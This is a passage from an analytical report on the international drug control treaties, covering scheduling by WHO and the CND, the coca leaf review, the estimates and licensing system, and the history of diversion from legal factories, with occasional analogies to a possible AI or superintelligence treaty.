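| Votes needed | More in favour than against; abstentions do not count | 36 of the 53 members, so an abstention has the effect of a vote against |
| The CND's freedom | It can accept or reject WHO's recommendation, but cannot add a drug without one | It can go against WHO's recommendation or choose a different schedule |
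| Entry into force | When each state receives notice | 180 days after notice |
| Time limit for an appeal | 90 days | 180 days |
| Opting out | Not possible | A state can decline some of the controls in exceptional circumstances |

Any party can appeal to the UN's Economic and Social Council, which can confirm, alter or reverse the decision. Its ruling is final.

In March 2026 the CND added two powerful synthetic opioids to Schedule I of the Single Convention (WHO, 2026). It also added MDMB-FUBINACA to Schedule II of the 1971 treaty. Sellers spray this synthetic cannabinoid onto herbs or add it to vaping liquid.

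UNODC received its first report of MDMB-FUBINACA in 2015, more than ten years before the vote, but most of that time passed before the formal review began. Only four countries reported the substance in 2023, but seventeen did in 2024. UNODC's *Three new psychoactive substances and coca leaf under critical review* (2025) announced WHO's review in August 2025, and the vote came seven months later. The procedure can therefore be fairly quick once a substance has attracted attention.

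### Does scheduling follow science?

WHO supplies the medical findings, and the CND is supposed to act on them. In March 2026, the CND accepted WHO's advice on all three new substances. But these were easy cases because none of the three had a recognised medical use, so no hospital or pharmaceutical company stood to lose anything.

Commercial interests played a part in scheduling from the beginning. When governments negotiated the first treaty with separate drug groups, in 1931, Germany was the leading manufacturer of codeine. Hallam and colleagues recount that Germany refused to sign unless codeine had lighter rules than morphine and heroin, and the other governments conceded. Germany's medical argument, that codeine was safer, was reasonable, so in this case science also supported the rules that industry wanted.

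They disagreed about dronabinol, a medical form of THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis. In 2006 WHO's experts recommended moving it from Schedule II to Schedule III of the 1971 treaty, mainly because it relieves nausea in patients with cancer or HIV/AIDS. The experts had found very little illicit use, and the committee's secretary reminded delegates that people who wanted the drug's effect could get cannabis almost anywhere.

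At the CND's 2007 session, the United States objected that the recommendation lacked medical evidence, although the treaty obliges the CND to accept WHO's medical findings. American officials also feared that looser controls would send the wrong signal during the US debate over medical cannabis. They proposed a decision by consensus, and the chair agreed after seeing what he called "a lot of nodding". The CND never voted, and no country could challenge the outcome because a decision not to vote cannot be appealed.

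Governments can also bypass the schedules, as they did with ketamine, which is often the only anaesthetic available in poor countries. WHO's experts advised against international control in 2006 and 2012, warning of a public health crisis in places with no affordable alternative. Meanwhile, the CND had passed resolutions urging states to control ketamine under national law, and the INCB repeatedly pressed them to do so. The experts complained that a form of international control had emerged without any scientific assessment.

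Before the 1961 conference, WHO had described cannabis as practically obsolete in medicine, and the draft treaty contained a special section prohibiting it. Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma report that India objected, partly to protect the traditional use of bhang, a preparation made from the leaves. Other delegates argued that research might yet find medical benefits. The conference dropped the ban and left the leaves out of the treaty's definition of cannabis, but it put cannabis itself in both Schedule I and Schedule IV.

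In December 2020 the CND voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to follow a recommendation from WHO's experts and remove cannabis from Schedule IV. The drug remains in Schedule I, so the treaty still limits it to medicine and science. Under the 1971 treaty's rules, the change would have needed 36 votes, so it would have failed.

### The coca leaf review

The dispute over coca leaf is harder to describe as politics overriding science. Indigenous peoples in the Andes and the Amazon have used the leaf for thousands of years. *The World Health Organization coca review* (Jelsma, 2026) reports that the leaf typically contains 0.2 to 0.8 per cent cocaine, and that chewing it or drinking it as tea has a mild effect comparable to that of coffee. Yet the leaf is in Schedule I alongside cocaine. Bolivia requested a review in June 2023, and Colombia endorsed the request a year later.

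Jelsma and Walsh report in *Coca Chronicles* that the academic experts commissioned by WHO found no evidence that using coca leaf does meaningful harm to public health. WHO's Expert Committee still recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I, because making cocaine from it is easy and profitable. The committee proposed no change, so the CND had nothing to vote on in March 2026.

Jelsma and Walsh, who wanted the coca leaf removed, argue that the committee misread the treaty. They write that WHO had previously applied the convertibility test only to chemicals that a manufacturer turns into a drug by altering their molecules. A solvent only extracts the cocaine already in the leaf. WHO replied that the spirit of the treaty covers anything people can easily turn into something dangerous. The committee's members were specialists in fields such as pharmacology and psychiatry, so they relied on WHO's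 lawyers and on observers from the INCB and UNODC for advice on this legal question.

The two sides also disagree about what removal would do. Infobae's *Gustavo Petro llegó a Europa después de votar* (2026) cites the INCB's finding that world cocaine production rose by 34 per cent in one year, to more than 3,700 tonnes in 2023. France warned that changing the leaf's status would probably make cocaine more available.

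In response, Jelsma and Walsh calculate that a trafficker would need about 700,000 coca tea bags to extract one kilogram of cocaine. At Colombian shop prices the tea would cost almost $90,000, while a kilogram of cocaine sells for about $20,000 wholesale in Europe. This convincingly answers fears about tea, but not fears about leaf sold in bulk. For bulk leaf, they rely on the treaty's separate rules on growing and trading coca, which would remain in force. The rise in production is inconclusive, since it happened while the leaf was already in Schedule I.

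National exemptions still allow some narrowly limited use of the coca leaf. At a state vocational school in Popayán, Colombia, apprentice bakers make rolls with coca flour under a special permit. SRF's *Ist Koka nicht gleich Kokain?* reports that the bread may not leave the school.

The Expert Committee broadly accepted that traditional use of coca leaf does little harm, but kept the leaf in Schedule I because traffickers make cocaine from it. That was a judgement about crime and trade, on which pharmacologists have no special authority. Controls on computing power would likewise target what people make with it, and people who use it for other purposes would raise similar objections.

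### Should governments have the last word?

There is a good case for letting governments overrule the experts. Putting a drug on a schedule creates work for police, courts and customs officers, and may end a legal trade or an old custom. WHO's doctors can estimate how addictive a drug is, but they are unelected, and an elected government has to answer to voters for how much policing it decides that risk justifies. The 1971 treaty divides the work roughly this way. WHO's findings are decisive on medical and scientific matters, and the CND can also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors.

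This defence only partly applies to the CND. Some of its members are not elected governments, and its decisions under the Single Convention bind every party to the treaty, although most parties have no seat on it. Members do not have to explain their votes, so it is hard to tell a considered view of social harms from a wish to look tough on drugs. Political control is also not the only workable arrangement. Under the 1931 treaty, the League of Nations' Health Committee had the decisive say on which drugs to control and how strictly.

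Hallam and colleagues suggest either ending the CND's broad power to reject WHO's recommendations or requiring the CND to justify each rejection under explicit, published criteria. The second option fits the case for political control better, because governments would keep the decision and the public could see their reasons. The CND has since voted 30 to 3, with 18 abstentions, to have independent experts review the whole drug control system. Infobae reports that the United States, Argentina and Russia voted against the review, and that governments expect to debate the findings in 2027.

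## How do licences, estimates and quotas hold legal supply to legal need?

The Single Convention uses licences and permits to control who handles a drug and where each shipment goes, and yearly estimates to cap each country's total, because scheduling a drug does not itself limit how much of it companies may make. Governments introduced much of this system after the scandals of the 1920s, when legal factories supplied smugglers.

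### From a poppy field to a patient

India produced almost 98 per cent of the world's legal opium in 2023, according to the *Report of the International Narcotics Control Board for 2024* (2025). At the Board's conversion rate, it takes about nine kilograms of opium to make one kilogram of morphine.

Under Article 23 of the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs 1961*, a country that grows poppies for opium must put a government agency in charge of the crop. The agency chooses the plots and licenses the farmers, and each licence states how much land the farmer may plant. Farmers must deliver their whole crop to the agency, which must buy and take possession of it within four months of the end of the harvest. The agency also has a monopoly on importing, exporting and wholesaling opium, so farmers have no other legal buyer.

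Manufacturers now extract most morphine from poppy straw, the dried plant, without anyone collecting opium first. Factories made 178.8 tons of morphine worldwide in 2023, while that year's opium crop contained enough for only 31.5 tons. The rules for straw, in Article 25, are much lighter than those for opium and do not require an agency, licensed plots or compulsory purchase. A government must only ensure that nobody takes opium from the plants and adequately control the manufacture of drugs from the straw. Straw is bulky and yields morphine only after processing, so there is more reason to guard the factory than the field.

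Article 29 requires a licence to manufacture drugs. The licence authorises both the company and its premises, according to the chapter *Manufacture and Importation of Drugs* in *Legal Aspects of International Drug Control*. The company also needs periodic permits that state which drugs it may make and how much of each. These permits divide the national total among manufacturers, and the United States does this through quotas. State-owned factories do not need a licence, but their output counts towards the national total.

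Suppose a wholesaler in another country orders the kilogram. Under Article 31, the paperwork goes as follows:

1. The wholesaler obtains an import certificate from its own government.
2. The manufacturer shows this certificate to its government and applies for an export authorisation, which covers one shipment and states the quantity, the names of both companies and a deadline.
3. One copy of the authorisation travels with the morphine, and the exporting government sends another to the importing government.
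4. After delivery, the importing government returns the authorisation with a note of how much actually arrived.

Officials must detain any morphine shipment that crosses a border without an export authorisation. If a shipment passes through a third country, nobody there may process or repack it without permission. Governments can now exchange authorisations electronically through an INCB system, which makes forgery harder, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026).

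Article 30 governs the last stage. The wholesaler needs a licence for its business and its premises, and the government must prevent it from accumulating more morphine than its business normally requires. Doctors and researchers are exempt from the trade licence while doing their authorised work. A government may also require doctors to write prescriptions on an official numbered form.

Both governments report the shipment to the INCB in their quarterly trade returns, due within a month of the quarter's end. Their annual returns, due by 30 June of the following year, cover manufacture, consumption, stocks and seizures. Under Article 1, a drug counts as consumed once a supplier has delivered it for retail sale, medical use or research. The international returns therefore stop tracking the kilogram when it reaches the pharmacy, before any patient has taken it.

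### The yearly limit

In its estimates for the coming year, each government states how much of each drug it expects doctors and scientists to use, how much its factories will turn into other drugs, and how large its stocks should be at the end of the year. Countries that grow opium poppies add the area and location of their fields, and countries that make synthetic drugs add the number of factories and the planned output of each. Governments must also tell the INCB how they made their estimates.

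Article 21 turns these estimates into a limit. For each drug in any one year:

> manufacture + imports ≤ medical and scientific use + use in making other drugs + exports + additions to stock + special purposes

Drugs used medically, converted into other drugs or acquired for special purposes count only up to the estimated amounts, and drugs added to stock count only up to the estimated stock level. "Special purposes" are a government's needs outside the ordinary medical supply, such as those of its armed forces.

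Suppose that in one year a country's hospitals use 400 kilograms of morphine, its factories turn 2,600 kilograms into codeine, its exporters sell 300 kilograms abroad and its stocks rise by 100 kilograms, with nothing for special purposes. If all this is within its estimates, the limit is:

> 400 + 2,600 + 300 + 100 = 3,400 kg

If the country imported 1,200 kilograms, its factories could make up to 2,200 kilograms. If police also recovered 50 kilograms of stolen morphine and the government released it to hospitals, the limit would fall by 50 kilograms.

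Most morphine is normally converted into other drugs. Worldwide, only 18 per cent of the morphine made in 2023, about 32.5 tons, was consumed directly. The codeine made from the rest is still controlled, because each drug has its own limit.

The limit also depends on actual use. If the hospitals in the example used only 300 of their 400 kilograms, the limit would fall to 3,300, and the 100 kilograms left over would be an excess. An inflated estimate therefore does not entitle a country to keep accumulating unused morphine.

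The importing country's estimate, rather than the exporting country's, limits exports. Article 31 forbids a government from knowingly allowing an export that would exceed the importing country's total estimate, apart from drugs intended for re-export. A large manufacturing country can therefore make far more morphine than its own patients need, but only if other governments have declared a need for it.

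This check has a gap when the importing country also makes the drug. Exporters compare their shipments with that country's total estimate, which does not subtract its own production. In the example, that total is 3,100 kilograms, the limit without the exports. Foreign companies could ship all 3,100 kilograms without exceeding it, even if local factories had already made 2,200. The importing government could prevent this by refusing import certificates. If it did not, the excess might become clear only when the annual returns arrived, as much as eighteen months after the drug was made.

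The gap is wider for drugs that governments need for special purposes, such as supplying their armies. The treaty bars the INCB from questioning governments' statistics on these drugs, and governments do not have to file returns on their special stocks. This was probably tolerable for morphine, since armies need a limited amount to treat wounded soldiers. A superintelligence treaty with the same clause would leave military laboratories out of its accounts.

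### Missing and mistaken estimates

If a government sends no estimate, Article 12 requires the INCB to set one as far as possible, working with that government where practicable. In 2024, 33 countries operated on estimates the INCB had set. The INCB also asks states outside the treaty for estimates, and the UN Information Service attributes much of the system's success to its coverage of every state. Without an estimate, exporters would have no ceiling to check a shipment against. They might refuse to supply the country's hospitals, or sell the country far more than it could use.

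The INCB can ask governments for more information about any estimate they submit. It can change a figure only with the government's consent, a condition states insisted on when they negotiated the treaty. If the two disagree, the INCB can publish its own estimate, but Article 12 does not specify which of the two figures exporters must then follow.

War or disaster can make even a careful estimate useless. IDPC's *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025) explains that the treaties allow controlled medicines to move quickly in an emergency, without import authorisations or estimates. In ordinary times, a government that needs more than it estimated must send a supplementary estimate and explain why.

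A low estimate is harder to correct than a high one. Article 21 limits supply but sets no minimum, so a country that underestimates its need for morphine breaks no limit. INCB (2026) notes that the world has enough raw material for opioid painkillers, and that poor access in some countries may result from estimates that do not reflect medical need. The INCB can query a low figure, but most of its information comes from the government that submitted the figure. A health ministry whose doctors seldom prescribe morphine can truthfully report that they use very little.

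The 1971 treaty, by comparison, does not require governments to submit estimates for psychotropic substances. Under UN resolutions, governments are instead asked for "assessments" of their needs, which they may leave unchanged for years. By November 2024 every country and territory except South Sudan had sent at least one, but 64 governments had not fully revised theirs for three years or more.

In 2023, 101 countries and territories imported more of at least one psychotropic substance than their assessments allowed, and the INCB counted 310 such cases. For narcotic drugs, it queried only 18 countries about possible excess imports or exports that year. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the psychotropic count includes every excess and the narcotic count includes only those the INCB took up with a government. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the compulsory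 yearly estimates for narcotic drugs keep trade closer to declared need.

### After a breach

When a country makes and imports more than its limit, the INCB deducts any excess left at the end of the year from the next year's limit. If the factories in the example made 2,500 kilograms instead of 2,200 and the extra 300 remained unused, the country could make or import 300 kilograms less the following year.

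The INCB can act sooner if trade returns show that exporters have sent a country more of a drug than its total estimate. It may notify the exporting states, which must then stop authorising exports of that drug to the country for the rest of the year. They can resume if the country sends a supplementary estimate covering both the excess and the extra amount it needs. In exceptional cases, an exporting government can also allow a shipment it considers essential for treating the sick.

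The INCB can also reduce a country's opium estimate for a later year if the country has not kept production within its estimates and a significant amount of opium has reached the illegal market. The reduction can equal all or part of that amount. The INCB must consider the growing season, existing export contracts and any new controls the government has introduced.

For more serious failures, the INCB can use Article 14, under which its measures become gradually more public:

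- It proposes consultations or asks the government to explain itself.
- It calls on the government to take particular remedial measures.
- It proposes a study inside the country. The government may refuse, and it must approve any outside experts who take part.
- It reports the matter to the other parties, the CND and the UN's Economic and Social Council.
- It recommends that other countries stop selling drugs to the country, buying from it, or both.

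Each decision needs the support of two-thirds of the INCB's full membership, which means nine of its thirteen members. The INCB can also propose consultations with a government whose country has become, or may become, an important centre of the illegal trade, even if that government has done nothing wrong.

The trade stop at the end of this list, under Article 14, is legally weaker than the one in Article 21. A party that receives an Article 21 notice must stop exporting, whereas under Article 14 the INCB can only recommend a stop, and the target country can take the matter to the Economic and Social Council. Article 14 also lacks Article 21's exception for treating the sick. The INCB would therefore have good reason to hesitate, because if other countries followed its recommendation in full, a country without its own factories could run out of morphine, and patients would suffer more than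 the officials responsible.

Outsiders cannot count how often the INCB has used Article 14, because the INCB must keep its early requests and consultations confidential unless it alerts other governments to the matter. The INCB calls the trade stop a last resort.

The INCB has no power under these articles to enter a factory or search a warehouse. It visits countries to assess how well they apply the treaties, but it made no visits in 2024 because the United Nations was short of cash.

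### How complete are the accounts?

Because the INCB cannot inspect for itself, its controls depend on governments sending figures that are complete, accurate and on time. Many do not. The INCB had received the following by 1 November 2024:

| Information due | Deadline | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for 2025 | Set by the INCB | 167 countries and territories (78 per cent) |
| Annual statistics for 2023 | 30 June 2024 | 161 countries and territories (75 per cent) |
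| All four quarterly trade returns for 2023 | One month after each quarter | 158 governments (74 per cent) |

By the deadline, 99 governments had sent their annual statistics, compared with 117 a year earlier. A further 14 governments sent some of their quarterly returns, and 42 sent none.

Most of the large producers, manufacturers and traders did file annual statistics, so the missing returns probably account for a small share of the world's drugs. But the INCB is also concerned about the quality of the data, particularly from major producing and manufacturing countries, where an error could matter more than a missing return from a small importer.

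When an exporter's figures do not match an importer's, the INCB asks both governments to explain. It opened inquiries with 32 countries about their 2023 trade in narcotic drugs, and 21 had replied by November 2024. Most of the discrepancies arose because officials had made clerical errors, listed a transit country as the buyer, or included Schedule III medicines without marking them as such. Some governments stood by their figures, so the INCB followed up with their trading partners.

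The INCB concludes that governments run the import and export system "without major challenges". The replies it received support this, but 11 of the 32 countries had not answered, and neither had 12 of the 18 it had asked about possible excess trade. A government that had allowed a diversion would have more reason to stay silent than one that had mistyped a number. The INCB's confidence may still be justified, but the missing replies are not evidence for it.

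### Who may grow opium for export?

Estimates determine how much opium the world can use legally, but not which countries may supply it. Article 24 settles this partly by favouring countries that were already exporting. A party that exported its own opium during the ten years before 1 January 1961 may continue. Any other party must first notify the INCB if it plans to export up to five tons a year, or the Economic and Social Council if it plans to export more. Either body can recommend against the plan.

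The two recommendations have different effects because Article 24 also restricts buyers. Other parties may import opium from a small newcomer once it has notified the INCB, even if the INCB advised against the plan, but they may import from a large newcomer only if the Council has approved its plan. The Council can therefore keep such a country out of the legal export market, although the country may still grow opium for its own needs.

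There is a reasonable case for favouring established exporters. Their farmers already depended on the crop, and some might have sold to smugglers if they had lost their legal buyers. A market with few sellers is also easier to monitor. Article 24 requires any country that wants to start or expand production to consider the world's need for opium, to avoid a surplus. Surplus opium has to be stored, and stored opium is a target for theft.

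But an export record from the 1950s is poor evidence of how well a country controls its opium today. A new exporter with excellent controls still has to give notice and, for larger amounts, get the Council's approval, while an established exporter keeps its place unless it breaks other rules. Protection from competition may also keep prices unnecessarily high for countries that struggle to afford morphine. Industrial states and opium growers both bargained for their own products when negotiating the treaty, and this clause benefits the growers. The American and Chinese vetoes in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would similarly favour today's leaders.

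Article 24 matters less than it once did because it applies only to opium. A country can start growing poppies for straw without asking the Council. World opium production fell from 847 tons in 2004 to 288.5 tons in 2023, and even India has begun to report growing poppies for straw. Stocks of poppy straw and the concentrate made from it rose in 2023, which the INCB takes as a sign that supply exceeds demand. The treaty's rule against overproducing opium does not cover that surplus, and the estimates limit only how much of it factories can turn into drugs.

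## How was diversion from legal factories and international trade handled?

In the 1920s, licensed European factories supplied drug smugglers with morphine, heroin and cocaine by the ton, so smugglers seldom needed secret laboratories. The Hague Convention of 1912, the first drug treaty, required governments only to "use their best endeavours" to limit these drugs to medical and other legitimate purposes, and set up no international body to check on them. According to *Esters of Morphine* (1953), factories kept making more heroin, and traffickers easily diverted huge quantities of it.

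The League of Nations took over the problem in 1920. According to Renborg (1964), who had worked in the League's secretariat, the secretariat analysed import and export returns and conservatively estimated that at least 100 tons of narcotics had gone from countries with licensed factories to unknown destinations between 1925 and 1929. Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter (2012), in *Change is Possible*, give a lower figure, about 16 tons of morphine and heroin a year, or 80 tons over the same period. The League's total may also include cocaine, which would explain part of the difference. For 1929, the League's Opium Board counted twelve tons of morphine beyond the world's legitimate needs, according to the newspaper report *Large World Surplus*.

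These figures all depend on what governments reported. Nobody had traced the missing drugs, and the totals would also leave out any output that a factory hid from its government.

### The Naarden factory

One of the largest known leaks ran through a chemical factory at Naarden in the Netherlands. The Dutch government reported on the factory to the League's Opium Advisory Committee in January 1929. The factory had bought much of its morphine, heroin and cocaine from Switzerland and exported the drugs through agents in Vienna, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Drugs* (1929). The British delegate, Malcolm Delevingne, said that one Swiss firm had sent the factory 60,000 ounces of heroin, about 1,700 kilograms, labelled as goods in transit.

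The Dominion's *The Drug Evil* (1929) reports that a Dutch police investigation found that a firm, almost certainly the same one, exported 3,015 kilograms of heroin, 932 of morphine and 60 of cocaine in 1927 and the first half of 1928, mostly to China, Japan, Turkey and Austria. Delevingne's totals were slightly higher. He said that the heroin the factory had imported in 1927, nearly two tons, would have met Britain's needs for twelve years (*Drugs from Holland* (1929)). The Japanese delegate said that China's entire medical need for heroin was less than 5 per cent of what Naarden had shipped.

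The traffickers seem to have relied on each government looking at only one part of the chain. Switzerland let the heroin leave the country because it believed the Dutch firm was thoroughly respectable, and its delegate admitted this had been imprudent. The Netherlands had allowed the factory to handle narcotics. Neither government had to find out whether the drugs were going to a doctor or pharmacist.

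Once the Dutch authorities understood the trade, they withdrew the factory's permission to make or handle narcotics. Police arrested or deported the Vienna agents and seized many of the consignments. The committee's president welcomed the end of a business that he said accounted for a third of the world's narcotics production. But he added that the trafficker and his chief Swiss agent were already operating from another country.

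### 1925: a certificate for each shipment

Governments had already agreed on a remedy for this kind of trade in the Geneva Convention of 1925, which introduced the import certificates and export authorisations that governments still use for narcotic drugs. Swiss officials would no longer have to judge whether a foreign customer was respectable, because the customer's own government had to vouch for the order. The convention came into force in September 1928, a few months after the last Naarden exports that the Dutch police counted.

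The convention also created the Permanent Central Opium Board, a panel of independent experts and a forerunner of today's INCB. The Board monitored trade statistics for signs that a country was accumulating more drugs than it needed. If it found such signs, it could recommend that other countries stop exporting drugs to that country, even if that country had never joined the convention.

None of this limited how much a factory could make. The American delegation had instructions not to sign any treaty without such a limit, and it walked out when the conference refused to consider one. A licensed manufacturer could still produce far more heroin than medicine needed, then look for a government that would allow its export.

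In June 1924 Congress prohibited imports of opium for making heroin, and American drug companies soon stopped producing the drug. Smugglers still kept American addicts supplied, and the traffic peaked in the late 1920s, according to the United Nations article *Heroin as a Wonder Drug* (1953). Factories in other countries continued to serve the illegal American market, so the Americans had reason to care about them. A purely American ban on superintelligence would have a similar weakness if developers elsewhere could sell Americans access to their systems.

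### 1931: a limit on the total

After hearing about Naarden, the Opium Advisory Committee concluded that the League would have to limit production. Egypt added to the pressure in 1929 and 1930 by reporting that uncontrolled factories in Turkey were flooding the Middle East with drugs.

The committee's first plan was a quota system that would divide the world's manufacture among the countries already making narcotics. Most delegates at the 1931 conference in Geneva refused to give those countries what amounted to a monopoly. Delevingne, one of the main architects of the League's controls, was so offended that he withdrew his help. The French delegate, Gaston Bourgois, drafted a replacement with the Japanese delegation almost overnight.

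The system of yearly estimates, which governments still use, capped production without specifying who could produce. A new Supervisory Body examined the estimates and set them for countries that sent none, including those that had not joined the treaty, so that traffickers could not exploit a missing estimate to place a large order.

The 1931 Convention also made an embargo compulsory if exports to a country were going to exceed its estimates, whereas under the 1925 treaty the Board could only recommend one. In 1934, the League's Assembly reported that the Board had used the new power several times in the previous year.

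Some delegates wanted to go further and abolish heroin. Their opponents replied that it had medical value and that traffickers could easily make it from morphine. They also argued that practically none of the heroin exported under import certificates was reaching smugglers. If that was true, the 1925 rules were already working wherever governments applied them. However, several of the countries that resisted abolition also manufactured the drug. The conference compromised by banning heroin exports except to countries that did not make the drug, requested it and supplied an import certificate.

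When the convention took effect in 1933, TIME reported that six of the eight largest manufacturing countries had agreed to its limits. The Netherlands and Japan had not yet done so. Paoli and colleagues also point to loopholes for manufacturing states and to Article 26, which allowed a state to join without accepting any responsibility for its colonies.

### Where the factories went

As controls tightened in western Europe, some manufacturers moved. At a conference of manufacturers in London before the 1931 negotiations, a southern European country unexpectedly claimed a quota for morphine and heroin. It said it had exported over two tons of morphine and over four tons of heroin in the first six months of 1930, but nobody could find these drugs in the statistics of legal imports. Renborg does not name the country, but his description fits Turkey.

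Western European firms had moved their whole business to another country after the 1925 Convention cut into their exports. Its government had licensed them without understanding the danger, and it did not control where the drugs went. The League's committee summoned the country to a public meeting and severely criticised its foreign minister. The government cancelled the licences immediately and joined the drug treaties. The committee soon did the same with two more countries in the region.

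Bulgaria became a base for manufacturers that Turkey had expelled. One factory that opened there in October 1931 made 1,500 kilograms of heroin in its first months. Smugglers carried the heroin in trunks through Germany and France, to Hamburg for the American market and to Marseilles for Egypt and the Far East. Bulgaria closed its factories after the League's committee took up the matter.

Some producers then switched to operating without licences. The League of Nations' *Report to the Council on the Work of the Twenty-First Session* (1936) counts 54 clandestine factories that police had found since 1929, most of them small. Of these, 33 were in Shanghai, Tientsin, Dairen and Hankow, 13 were in Turkey and 8 were elsewhere. China was a convenient place to hide a factory because foreign powers ran concessions and leased territories there, outside the jurisdiction of Chinese police. Their operators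 sent no returns to Geneva, so the Board could not detect clandestine factories from its accounts.

A government could also break the rules deliberately. The American narcotics commissioner reported that a factory in Seoul, which Japan operated while it ruled Korea, made 2,571 kilograms of heroin in 1938 and 1939. Japan consigned 2,400 kilograms to the state drug monopoly in Japanese-occupied Manchuria. All of China, including Manchuria, had normally needed about 15 kilograms a year. Certificates and estimates could reveal a government's carelessness to its neighbours, but they gave the League no way to stop a government that ran the trade itself.

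### Did the treaties cause the fall?

*Heroin as a Wonder Drug* reports that the world's acknowledged heroin production fell from nearly 4,000 kilograms in 1930 to about 1,100 in 1934 and about 600 in 1935. The real fall was probably larger. The country that surprised the London conference claimed to have exported more heroin in half of 1930 than the official world production figure for the whole year, so that figure must have left out much of its output.

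But a fall in legal production does not prove that less heroin reached addicts. Egypt, where an estimated half a million people were addicted to drugs in the late 1920s, offers a better test because its police recorded how often they seized each drug:

| Year | Seizures with heroin | Seizures with hashish | Seizures with opium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 8,150 | 1,865 | 720 |
| 1929 | 10,000 | 2,935 | 681 |
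| 1930 | 7,456 | 2,534 | 756 |
| 1931 | 6,947 | 2,789 | 1,433 |
| 1932 | 1,685 | 1,759 | 989 |
| 1933 | 377 | 1,214 | 1,052 |
| 1934 | 261 | 1,173 | 992 |

Seizures depend on police effort as well as on the amount of a drug in circulation. Hashish and opium seizures help to separate the two, because neither drug came from licensed heroin factories. Between 1931 and 1933, hashish seizures fell by more than half and opium seizures by about a quarter, so the police may have been less active or all smuggling may have become harder. But heroin seizures fell by 95 per cent, so something must also have happened to the supply of heroin in particular.

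The dates make it hard to credit either treaty alone. Egypt's worst year for heroin was 1929, after the 1925 Convention had come into force, and the police still made almost 7,000 heroin seizures in 1931. The steepest drop came in 1932, before the manufacturing limits of the 1931 Convention took effect. It followed the closure of the Turkish factories, which had become Egypt's main source after stricter controls cut off supplies from western Europe.

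The treaties still contributed to those closures. The 1925 Convention had made western Europe a worse place to sell from, and the League's inquiries and public criticism then embarrassed governments elsewhere that hosted the firms that had left. The best evidence is that manufacturers moved heroin factories to Turkey and then to Bulgaria, which was expensive and which they would have had no reason to do if they could still have exported freely from Switzerland.

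Renborg is more confident, writing that the 1925 Convention "quickly proved entirely effective" in curtailing the illicit traffic, and that thefts, forged prescriptions and a few unethical doctors soon accounted for the remaining leaks from legal supply. His account of how the League worked is valuable, but he is judging a system he helped to run, and the Turkish episode he describes contradicts "entirely effective". Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma summarize the 1925 rules more convincingly. They say the certificates regulated trade between countries that had signed, but part of the manufacture and traffic moved to countries that had not.

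Paoli and colleagues are even more sceptical. They call it "debatable" how much credit the treaties deserve for the marked shrinking of the world opiate market between about 1900 and 1960. They cite research showing that opiate addiction in the United States began to fall around the turn of the century, about fifteen years before the main federal drug law. American doctors had learned how addictive opiates were and were prescribing them more sparingly. British consumption also began to fall before Parliament restricted it.

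The two sides are partly answering different questions. More careful doctors can explain why fewer Americans became addicted through medical treatment, but not why a licensed factory stopped shipping heroin to China. The League has the stronger case on diversion from factories. It reported in 1936 that, except in Japan, the amount of licensed factories' output found in the illicit traffic was "insignificant", because world manufacture had come so close to legitimate need that hardly anything was left to divert. Smugglers were also selling more adulterated drugs, as one would expect if their supplies had become scarce.

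It is much less certain whether the treaties reduced drug use overall. The Opium Board acknowledged in 1947 that control had been worldwide for only six years, from 1931 to 1936, before some countries stopped sending statistics. Boister records in his historical note for the United Nations that the illicit traffic grew late in the Second World War and again in the 1950s. By then it depended largely on secret laboratories and uncontrolled opium, which the rules for licensed factories did not cover.

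### Sedatives and stimulants after 1971

Psychotropic drugs provide a second test, because governments began to control them without requiring estimates, the main remedy of 1931. The 1971 Convention required permits for international shipments of the most tightly controlled substances. Narcotic drugs had been in much the same position between 1928 and 1933, when each shipment needed papers but there was no cap on the total.

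In the 1970s and 1980s, traffickers diverted large consignments of stimulants and of the sedatives methaqualone and secobarbital from legal trade, often with forged permits. A forger could give a manufacturer a fake import permit from a distant country. The permit would look valid to the manufacturer's government, which might never learn that it was forged unless it wrote to that country. Officials also had no estimate of the country's medical need, so they could not tell that the order was several times larger than its doctors could use.

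Governments responded with UN resolutions instead of a new treaty. The resolutions produced the voluntary assessments of need described in the previous section, and an exporting government can compare each order with the importing country's assessment. If an order would take the country above its assessment, officials can hold the shipment and ask the importing government whether the permit is genuine. Large diversions of the older sedatives and stimulants from international trade became much rarer in the following years.

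The assessments probably helped, but several countries had also stopped making or prescribing methaqualone, which left less legal supply to divert. The assessments are also looser than the estimates for narcotic drugs, and countries often import more than their assessments allow. Importing more than the assessment is not in itself diversion, and many of these countries may have needed more medicine than an old figure showed. But if exporters get used to seeing limits exceeded for innocent reasons, they are less likely to question a trafficker's order.

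### Do few detected cases mean few cases?

The INCB has found that the import and export system for narcotic drugs runs without major challenges, but this does not establish how much is diverted. The INCB looks for diversion mainly by comparing governments' trade returns. If a trafficker uses a forged permit, the exporting country will report a sale that the supposed importing country never recorded, and the INCB can ask both governments to explain.

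This works only if the supposed buyer's government reports its trade figures, so a forger could avoid detection by naming a country that doesn't. Electronic permits make forgery harder, but they help less if a trafficker bribes an official to issue a real permit for drugs that no hospital has ordered.

The League relied on police and informants as well as trade returns. Dutch police helped to uncover the Naarden trade. The newspaper report *Big Drugs Seizure* describes an anonymous, barely literate letter from Constantinople, which warned the League that a ship called the Cavalla was carrying a large amount of heroin to Europe. Within two hours, League officials had contacted twelve governments, and the authorities in Rotterdam later seized more than 200 pounds of the drug. Comparing trade returns would not have revealed the shipment, because smugglers do not declare their cargo.

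Evidence from the illegal market also suggests that very little morphine and heroin now leaks from legal international trade. In the 1930s, traffickers took on the expense and risk of running secret laboratories once they could no longer buy from licensed factories. Most heroin sold today comes from illegally grown opium. This evidence supports the INCB's confidence better than its trade returns do.

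The inference is weaker for prescription painkillers and sedatives. Illegal sellers often deal in real medicines, and investigators can seldom tell from a tablet whether it was diverted from an international shipment or from a warehouse or pharmacy after arrival. In the second case, the exporter's and importer's figures would still match.

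## Why did diversion continue inside countries?

The international accounts stop when a drug reaches a pharmacy, and by then many more people can divert it. In the United States, about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors must report suspicious orders, but about 1.7 million people and businesses are registered to handle controlled drugs. Most of them are doctors, pharmacists and other health workers.

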